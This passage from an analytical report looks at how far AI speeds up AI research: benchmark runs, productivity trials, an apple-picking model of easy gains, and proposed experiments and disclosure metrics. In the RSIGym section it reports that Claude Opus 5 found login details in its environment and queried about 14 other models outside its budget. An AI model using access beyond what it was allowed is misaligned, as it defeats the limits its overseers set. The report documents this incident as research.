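| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 | about 60% |

For comparison, contributors had put in about $200,000 worth of labour since January 2025. At that pace, Opus 4.8's whole contribution equals roughly a week of the community's work.

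The maintainer liked some of the changes, especially a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of its training runs. But he described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and he would have rejected tricks such as stopping training as soon as the error reached the target. Similarly, in ordinary software work, maintainers would reject about half of the AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, according to METR's *Notes*.

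The runs show that newer models contribute more, but they don't give a growth rate, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If people needed $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400, more than the planned budget for a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also points out that METR didn't test the newest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5.

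### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes much larger gains on a similar-sounding task. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

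The difference between 52-fold and 1.5% comes largely from the starting code. METR's agents started from code that people had already improved 78 times, while Anthropic's starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up and considers the comparison between models more informative. That comparison shows that models are getting better very quickly at optimising code towards a fixed goal.

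Research judgement seems to improve more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had led a session in an unproductive direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

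In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

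### Why the easy gains run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an AI agent can reach only the low ones, which it picks quickly and cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

q · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−r_H·x_H),

where q is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples and the second covers the high ones.

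Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money:

| Spending | Apples picked by AI alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,430 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,860 | 30% | 50% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,430. Doubling the agent's budget beyond that point adds almost nothing to its harvest, whereas people given twice the budget harvest nearly twice as much. The agent can replace $3,430 worth of human work only once on the same tree. In the models where AI does all the research, by contrast, a larger AI workforce always adds to research effort.

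In this example, a sensible developer would stop the agent after $1,350, when another dollar spent on people would achieve just as much. By then the agent has picked 22% of the apples, which would have cost about $2,510 using people alone. People then take over and pick about 10% of the remaining apples for every $1,000, the same rate as without AI, so the agent provides a one-time gain but doesn't change the pace of later progress.

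Each new model with a longer reach would provide another jump. If equal jumps came at regular intervals, progress would be faster than before but would not accelerate. It would accelerate only if the jumps grew or came more often. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a new model's gains will continue at the rate of its first few weeks.

Cunningham and Shetty also let the agent's reach grow with the number of apples picked, as it would if the apples were improvements to AI. Let k be how far the reach rises for each additional unit of apples, and f the density of apples just above the current reach. The agent then keeps extending its own reach by larger and larger steps if

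k · f · (1 − h) > 1,

where h is the share of those higher apples that people have already picked. Cunningham and Shetty state the condition without the last factor, which is correct only if people have picked none of them. If k · f is 1.5 and people have picked half, the result is 0.75, and each step is smaller than the last. By this logic, AI has a harder time sustaining its own progress in a field that people have already worked over thoroughly.

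The evidence fits the model fairly well. By April 2026, AI systems had helped with four recent speedrun records, two of which cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The largest human inventions made a much bigger difference. The Muon optimiser, for example, cut training time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 of them worked, for a total improvement of 11%, but he didn't consider the work ground-breaking. The value of such agent runs is uncertain. For March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional labour in one place and about a month in another.

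In METR's later runs, the gains from newer AI agents didn't stop as abruptly as they do in the model. Each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain, even after thousands of dollars had been spent. Returns still diminished quickly, but the agents had apparently not reached a fixed ceiling. The model also leaves out human discoveries that create new easy gains for AI, and the help AI gives people who still do research themselves.

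### Randomised trials of AI assistance

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 programming tasks, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. AI reduced task times by 18% for these ten and by 4% for the newcomers. Taken at face value, the returning developers' speed with AI rose from 0.84 to 1.22 times their speed without it, an improvement of about 45% in roughly half a year. But the 95% confidence interval for their change in task time runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, so the data are also consistent with no improvement.

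The second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part at all, a problem METR had made worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for this selection using assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. A severalfold gain for this group at that time therefore looks unlikely. The estimate is weak evidence about staff at AI laboratories in 2026, who had better models and more experience with them.

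### Why people report larger gains

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question, and three times as fast. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from its own poll of 130 research staff in March.

Part of the gap between these answers and the trials comes from better models, but METR gives good reasons to think that people also overestimate their gains. AI changes which tasks people choose, so the speedup on those tasks tends to overstate the value gained. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. The researcher would never have spent two days on it, so the display was probably worth less than two days of ordinary work.

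People also find it hard to imagine how long their work would take without AI. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the results of the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Anthropic agrees that the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower than fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that an outside organisation should instead interview employees and managers. Redwood would give most weight to staff who understand exactly which kind of gain they are being asked about. METR also recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work.

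### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the increase implies for research, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, an eightfold rise in code then makes a researcher

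8^0.5 = 2.83

times as productive. This result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, AI must have made coding more than eight times as fast, because researchers would have moved much of their time to other work and still produced eight times the code. That extra time raises their productivity too. If they are easy to substitute, coding must have sped up less, but researchers would be doing more of it. Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range.

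If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, no speed-up in coding could do more than double the useful output of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can partly make up for other work or that much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa sees both effects. AI may write more lines for the same function, and people at METR now generate tools that they would never have written by hand. He estimates 2.3 to 2.7 after allowing for AI's larger effect on less important code, and about 2 after also correcting for wordier code. His overall guess is 2.5.

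The 2.83-fold gain in productivity would speed up overall progress by a smaller factor, as would the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey. Progress would be 1.77 times as fast under a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55, and 1.5 times as fast with the elasticity of 0.40 implied by his estimate for the fourfold survey result. Both figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI has not doubled its pace of progress.

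### How fast AI's contribution is growing

Several of these sources cover more than one date, so they also allow a rough estimate of how much AI's contribution rises with capability. Dario Amodei provided another in February 2026, when he guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. The table converts each change to a rise per ECI point, assuming that the best score grew by 14 points a year:

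| Evidence | Period | Effect of AI, start to end | Rise per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials, returning developers | Early to late 2025 | 0.84 to 1.22 times | about 5% |
| METR's survey, value of work | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 times | 3% |
| Amodei's guess, total speed-up | August 2025 to February 2026 | 1.05 to 1.15–1.2 times | 1–2% |
| Anthropic's code output, Kwa's simplest model | Late 2025 to spring 2026 | 1.6 to 2.8 times | 8% |

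Apart from Amodei's guess, these figures describe people's productivity. With the earlier one-third weight on labour, they correspond to an increase in total effort of about 1 to 3% per point, while self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15%. On all four estimates, the loop would therefore have at most a fifth of the strength needed to reach that threshold.

None of these estimates is precise. The survey relies on people's memory of the previous year, the trials cover programmers outside the laboratories, and Amodei gave no calculation for his guess. Only that guess could include AI agents that do research on their own. Still, the errors would have to be large and mostly in the same direction to hide a loop near the threshold in this period.

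The figures don't clearly show whether the contribution per point is increasing. Amodei's guess implies a recent rise from a very low level. At Anthropic, code per person grew 2.3-fold from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, when staff began to use Mythos Preview, but only 1.4-fold in the next quarter. Respondents to METR's survey expected the value of their work with AI to rise from 2 times to 2.5 times by March 2027, a smaller proportional increase than they reported for the year before.

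### What the laboratories count as automation

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have cited figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader objected that engineers at a good company are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. That is a fair point about bad code, but code can work well and still contribute little to research. The share is also nearing 100%, so it has little room to rise as AI improves further.

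In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the writer Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's results on real research tasks that success rates had not kept climbing. The two companies' figures can't settle whether feedback is getting stronger, because Anthropic's measure who leads the work and OpenAI's measure whether a model can complete it, not how much sooner the next model arrives.

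### Why more automation can leave progress unchanged

AI may speed up one part of research, but work may then wait at the next. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Its staff also have many more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

Growing automation may also merely offset slower growth in other inputs. If staff and experimental compute grew twofold a year instead of threefold, AI would need to raise research effort by another 50% every year to maintain the old pace.

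*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that could help tell such cases apart: the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. If researchers moved from writing code to checking it, review would be the likely bottleneck. If a company employed fewer researchers as automation rose, AI would be replacing human effort more than adding to it. If more compute went to running AI researchers, less might be left for their experiments.

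Chan and colleagues also propose metrics for whether people can still oversee the research, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. They recommend that companies start with the data that are easiest to collect, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures. Outside organisations could estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources.

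No single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly. For example, the share of spending that goes to capital would rise if AI replaced researchers, but it would also rise if a laboratory simply bought more chips.

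## Which experiments and shocks would separate the two channels?

Separating the two channels requires changing one while holding the other fixed. A laboratory could give some research teams extra compute while every team uses the same AI model, so any difference in progress would come from compute. It could also give some teams a better model without changing their compute, which would show how much AI capability adds to research. Ordinary records contain few such comparisons because compute and AI assistance have usually grown together.

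Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from theory and existing data, and that experiments were the best way to make further progress. They proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, and testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of research labour as well as compute, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything, since a test at the frontier needs as much compute as a frontier training run.

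### Random compute budgets

Randomly assigning compute budgets, while keeping the teams and their AI models the same, would show how strongly the rate of discovery responds to experimental compute. The budgets have to be random because managers normally give more chips to the projects that look most promising. A similar problem affects tests of AI agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, found that runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 among runs with the same agent and model. But an agent may keep going because its search is going well, so success could explain the higher compute use.

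The experiment doesn't need extra chips. Half the teams could get two-thirds of their usual compute and the other half four-thirds, which makes a twofold difference. This would slow down some good projects. Teams might also lend each other chips, which would shrink the real difference between the groups.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version with AI agents in place of human researchers. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a very small test of this kind in *RSIGym*, an environment where an AI agent tries to improve a smaller model by changing its training data, its training settings and the software that connects it to tools. They gave Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra either $500 or $1,000 to raise the smaller model's score on each of two benchmarks. The score was higher with the larger budget in three of the four comparisons, but by less than three percentage points in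 two of them. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent almost twice as much and the smaller model scored six points lower.

With only one run per combination, luck could explain any of these differences. No run spent its full budget, so the extra money may not have removed any real constraint. The budget also excluded the compute used to run the research agents, which a comparison at equal compute would have to include.

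Meng and colleagues had to discard another run because Opus 5 found login details in its working environment that let it query about 14 other models without any charge to its budget. They stopped the run after it had used about six cents' worth of this extra compute. An agent that did this on a large scale would ruin any experiment that depends on a fixed budget.

The result also depends on how long the trial lasts. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research problems, gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. By then the agents were losing track of their earlier work and using more of their compute for retries and similar experiments. A five-hour trial would therefore show a higher return to compute than a fifty-hour one. Human teams probably level off much later, so results from AI agents may not apply to them.

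### Random access to older and newer models

A laboratory would measure feedback by varying the model instead. Completed trials have mostly compared work with AI to work without it, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much more a better model helps than an existing one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want a randomised trial of the effect of extra capability. They illustrate their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are one ECI point apart.

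That pair of models would be a poor choice for a real trial, because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gap between the two scores. Models ten points apart would give a more reliable estimate of the effect per point, though only as an average over that range.

The main drawback is that some teams would have to work with an outdated model, which few companies in a close race would accept for long. A company could more easily stagger the release, giving a new model to a random half of its teams six weeks before the rest. Six weeks might be too short, however, because some teams would still be learning to use the model while others would be making easy gains that soon run out.

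Teams with the old model might also reuse code that the new one wrote for their colleagues, which would make the new model look less useful than it is. The new model would look more useful than it is if it used more compute per task, say five times as much, and nobody counted this against the team's compute budget. The teams with the better model would then also have more compute, so the experiment would mix the two channels it was meant to separate.

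### Changing both at once

Two separate experiments would miss how compute and capability affect each other. A better model might be much more useful to a team that has enough chips to test its ideas. A crossed design can detect this by assigning teams at random to one of four combinations of model and compute. Suppose that after one quarter the average team in each group has raised algorithmic efficiency by the following amounts (all figures in this example are invented):

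| | Normal compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| New model | 23% | 33% |

With the old model, doubling compute raises the quarterly gain from 20% to 26%. The elasticity of discovery with respect to compute is therefore

ln(26/20) / ln 2 = 0.262 / 0.693 = 0.38.

At normal compute, the new model raises the gain from 20% to 23%, an effect of

ln(23/20) = 0.14

in natural-log units. At double compute, its effect is ln(33/26), or 0.24. The interaction is the difference between the two, about 0.10. If the effects of compute and the new model simply multiplied, the last group would have gained 29.9% instead of 33%.

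The interaction is direct evidence on whether AI researchers can make up for missing compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from historical data. If a better model works like a larger research staff, a positive interaction means labour and compute are hard to substitute, zero indicates the intermediate case, and a negative interaction means substitution is easy. In the example, each input is worth more when the other is plentiful, so a fixed stock of chips would increasingly hold back AI researchers.

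A laboratory would struggle to measure the interaction using human teams, because research results vary so much. Suppose luck and talent make the gains of otherwise identical teams vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, so that a team one standard deviation above the typical team gains about 65% more. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the laboratory would need about 200 teams in each group to detect the new model's effect at normal compute. To detect the interaction, it would need about 800 teams in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in total, which is more than any laboratory has.

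Large samples are more feasible with AI agents, since a laboratory can run the same agent hundreds of times. It can also reduce noise by giving every group the same problems. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated drug research, compares several models under different experimental budgets in the same 20 simulated worlds. Even with this matching, many results are uncertain. Going from no experiments to a simulated budget of $2 million changed Claude Opus 5's average score of about 41 by 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.7 to 9.0. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B gained 10.7 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 19.5. The test covers a different kind of research, but it suggests that 20 matched problems would be far too few to measure an interaction of 0.10.

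### From the experiment to the threshold

Suppose the two models in the worked example are two ECI points apart. The new model's effect of 0.14 at normal compute is then about 7% per point. It would be a mistake to compare this directly with the 15% threshold, because the threshold is stated in terms of research effort, while the experiment measures the rate of discovery. The two differ by λ, the exponent that describes how strongly discovery responds to effort:

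rise in effort per point = 0.07 / λ.

If λ is 1, the figure stays at 7%. If λ is lower, the same rise in discovery must have come from a larger rise in effort.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could give a rough value for λ. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so if managers expected 50% more progress from doubling both, λ would be ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.58. The new model would then add 12% to research effort per ECI point at normal compute and 20% at double compute. A loop too weak to sustain itself with today's chips could therefore sustain itself with twice as many, even if the number of chips then stayed fixed.

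Such a survey would take managers perhaps an hour. Their guesses could be wrong, but they can be checked against the experiment, in which doubling compute raised progress by 30%. If managers had guessed 80%, their other answers would deserve little trust.

The comparison with the threshold also requires several assumptions:

- The gap between the models really is two ECI points. If it were one or three, the 7% would become 14% or 5%.
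- The new model keeps producing gains at the same rate after its first quarter.
- The teams' discoveries also work in the laboratory's largest training runs.
- The estimates behind the 15% threshold are themselves correct.

A crossed experiment could therefore measure the effect of a new model well and still leave doubt about whether the feedback loop is above the threshold.

### Frozen compute over several generations

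One trial measures the strength of feedback at one level of capability. To find out whether the feedback is growing stronger, researchers would have to give each new model the same research problem and the same compute, as METR did on a small scale with the NanoGPT speedrun. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, could be adapted for this. An AI "Researcher" gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out. If testers changed only the Researcher and kept the coding agent the same, they could measure how much better judgement improves the results at fixed compute. They would also need to limit the compute each Researcher uses for its own reasoning.

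The starting point matters as much as the budget. If every model starts from the same code, the test measures how much more useful the models have become. If each model starts where its predecessor stopped, the test also reflects how much harder further progress has become. Testers could separate the two by running the old model from both starting points. In an invented example:

| Model | Starting point | Improvement |
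|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% |
| Old | New | 8% |
| New | New | 11% |

The old model's gain falls from 10% to 8%, so the problem has become harder by ln(10/8), or 0.22 log units. From the same new starting point, the new model gains 11%, which exceeds the old model's gain by ln(11/8), or 0.32 log units. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1.4, a ratio that resembles Burtsev's reproduction number R. On this evidence, each round of progress would more than offset the increase in difficulty.

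This interpretation is correct only if the new model's advantage comes from the discoveries that moved the starting point. If its developer also trained it with ten times the compute, some of the advantage comes from the extra compute. A strict test would use the discoveries from each round to train a successor with unchanged compute, then have that successor do the next round of research. This would require at least one extra training run per generation, so it would take much less compute with small models.

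Meng and colleagues tried a single step of this process. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an openly released Chinese model, to improve itself with a $500 budget. The version it selected raised the average score on six trial tasks from 0.58 to 0.75, but on the full set of 37 tasks it scored 0.563, compared with 0.567 for the original. The model had probably picked a version that did well on the six tasks by chance. Anyone who runs the test over several generations would need to confirm each improvement on fresh tasks, or lucky results would accumulate and look like progress.

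### When is a shock to compute a natural experiment?

An outside shock can sometimes substitute for a randomly assigned compute budget. Its timing must be unrelated to how well the research was going. It must also change the compute available to researchers, and affect their progress only through that change. The analyst also needs similar developers who were not affected by the shock, to estimate what would have happened without it.

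Suppose a warehouse fire destroys chips that several laboratories had ordered. Compared with unaffected laboratories, their research compute falls by 30% and their rate of discovery by 12%. The elasticity of discovery with respect to compute would then be

ln 0.88 / ln 0.70 = 0.36.

But if a third of the decline came from engineers leaving their research to look for replacement chips, the loss of compute directly reduced discovery by only 8%, and the elasticity is 0.23.

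Even a perfect shock of this kind measures only the compute channel. To learn about feedback, an analyst would have to compare how the same shortage affects laboratories whose AI models are better or worse at research. In this crossed design, the models would not be randomly assigned. Laboratories with better models might also have better staff, so the comparison would be less reliable than an experiment.

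### Export controls, shortages and training pauses

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They can substantially reduce a developer's access to compute, but they also have other effects. Companies that expect new rules can stockpile chips or rent computers abroad. Their governments may respond with subsidies, and their researchers may turn to methods that need less compute. Engineers may move to other countries, and the companies can still learn from research published elsewhere. Governments may also tighten controls because a rival's AI is improving quickly, in which case progress affects the timing of the controls. A sudden ban on chips that a company had already ordered would give cleaner evidence than a comparison of China and America over several years.

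A worldwide chip shortage has a different weakness, because it leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The richest laboratories can outbid others, and any laboratory can protect its research by giving customers less compute. Its research would then continue almost as before, and an analyst who saw only total supply might wrongly conclude that compute hardly matters.

Local delays are more promising. If a power company connects one new data centre six months late because a transformer failed, the delay is probably unrelated to the tenant's algorithms. The analyst should count only the unexpected part of the delay, since the laboratory will have planned for the date in its contract. Laboratories' own records also contain many smaller shocks, such as hardware failures that take chips away from some teams more or less at random. Most of these failures are probably too short to do more than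 postpone work, but one that lasted several weeks could show how much research depends on compute.

The training pauses of 2026 are harder to use. They followed safety concerns about the developers' most capable models, so their timing depended on AI progress. A pause can also change both channels at once. If a company stops its large training runs, it may have more chips for experiments. If it also stops using its strongest AI agents, it loses the research they were doing. Staff may also move from capability research to security. The most informative pause would remove only the AI agents, while people continued the same projects with the same chips. To identify such a case, outsiders would need to know what the company stopped and when, and where the compute and staff went.

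### How much would slower compute growth delay progress?

Whitfill and colleagues forecast what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute growth slowed and AI did not speed up its own development. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. In this projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace, and that the computing power available per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018.

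The forecast uses the version of the model that leaves out human researchers, in which halving compute growth also halves time-horizon growth. It assumes that this proportion stays the same and that any slowdown takes effect immediately.

Under these assumptions, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033. They would have reached it in 2029 if compute had kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was three years away arrives after four years, and one that was six years away arrives after ten.

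The delays are longer than in the main forecast if extra compute becomes less effective as models grow, which the data weakly suggest. With this adjustment, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. The delays would be shorter if compute became more effective. The delays are more useful than the calendar dates, because since 2025 time horizons have doubled faster than once every seven months, the rate the researchers started from.

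The forecast could also serve as a baseline for detecting feedback. If compute growth halved and growth in time horizons slowed by much less than half, something other than compute would have to make up the difference. That might be AI research assistance or additional human research. METR predicted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that developers would respond to limits on compute by investing more in algorithms. An analyst would therefore have to measure the growth in human research effort before attributing the rest to AI.

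### What would happen after compute stopped growing?

A complete stop in the growth of outside inputs would eventually separate weak feedback from strong, but not quickly. Suppose training compute, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year. At 6.5 ECI points per log unit, capability has then risen by about 14 points a year, close to the actual pace. Now both kinds of compute and all other outside inputs stop growing. The feedback exponent for algorithmic efficiency is 0.5 if the loop is weak and 1.3 if it is strong.

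Suppose also that the laboratory starts to use a better system in its own research every six months and releases each one six months later. The public would then see these gains:

| Months since compute stopped growing | ECI points gained in the last six months, weak loop | ECI points gained in the last six months, strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 18 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
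| 24 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| 42 | 1.4 | 13.1 |

For the first six months, the laboratory releases systems it had already developed, so progress seems unaffected. The pace then halves in both cases, because training runs are no longer growing and all further gains have to come from algorithms. The drop is just as large when feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration, so it doesn't show that compute had been driving progress and that feedback was weak.

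After two years, the total gains differ by only 4.4 points, about the margin of error on Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5. Scores for several models from different developers would reduce the uncertainty, but the strong loop would still not regain its old pace until late in the third year. If each development cycle took a year instead of six months, the public record would not begin to show a difference until the third year.

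The laboratory could tell the weak loop from the strong one a cycle before the public could, by tracking how much its algorithms improved before each release. Each six-month gain would be smaller than the last under the weak loop and larger under the strong one. A government or company that waited for public capability scores would lose much of the time it had to respond.

### Which figures should laboratories publish?

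The most useful information would help outsiders estimate the growth of compute, the growth of research effort, and what each new model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues name the biggest unknowns as the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, the division of research spending among inputs, and the direct contribution of AI models to research. A short list could cover all of these:

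| Figure | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each new model, including the later stages of training | How much of a jump in capability came from a larger training run |
| Spending on researchers, experiments and AI researchers, with the growth of each in real terms | The growth of research effort and the weight of each input |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, measured at several scales | Algorithmic progress, and whether it depends on growing training runs |
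| Results of successive models on the same research problem with the same compute | How much each gain in capability adds to research |
| Dates when staff began to use each model | The delay before a better model can affect its successors |

Companies probably have most of these figures already. Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily report how they divide their compute, but they consider this information highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and strategy. They rate the share of research spending that goes to compute as easy to report and only moderately sensitive. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose some information about training compute.

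A company could protect some of its secrets by publishing growth rates and shares instead of absolute amounts. For instance, it could set its experimental compute in one quarter to 100 and report later quarters relative to that. Outsiders could then calculate the growth of research effort without learning how many chips the company owns. Industry averages would reveal even less about each company, but they would hide the differences between companies that an analyst needs to study a local shock. A company that feared regulation might understate how much AI contributed to its research, so independent auditors could check the original figures in either case.

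If a company agreed to publish only two items, the best choices would be the training compute of its models and the results of the repeated research test. These would show how much more compute went into each model and how much more that model could contribute to research without extra compute.
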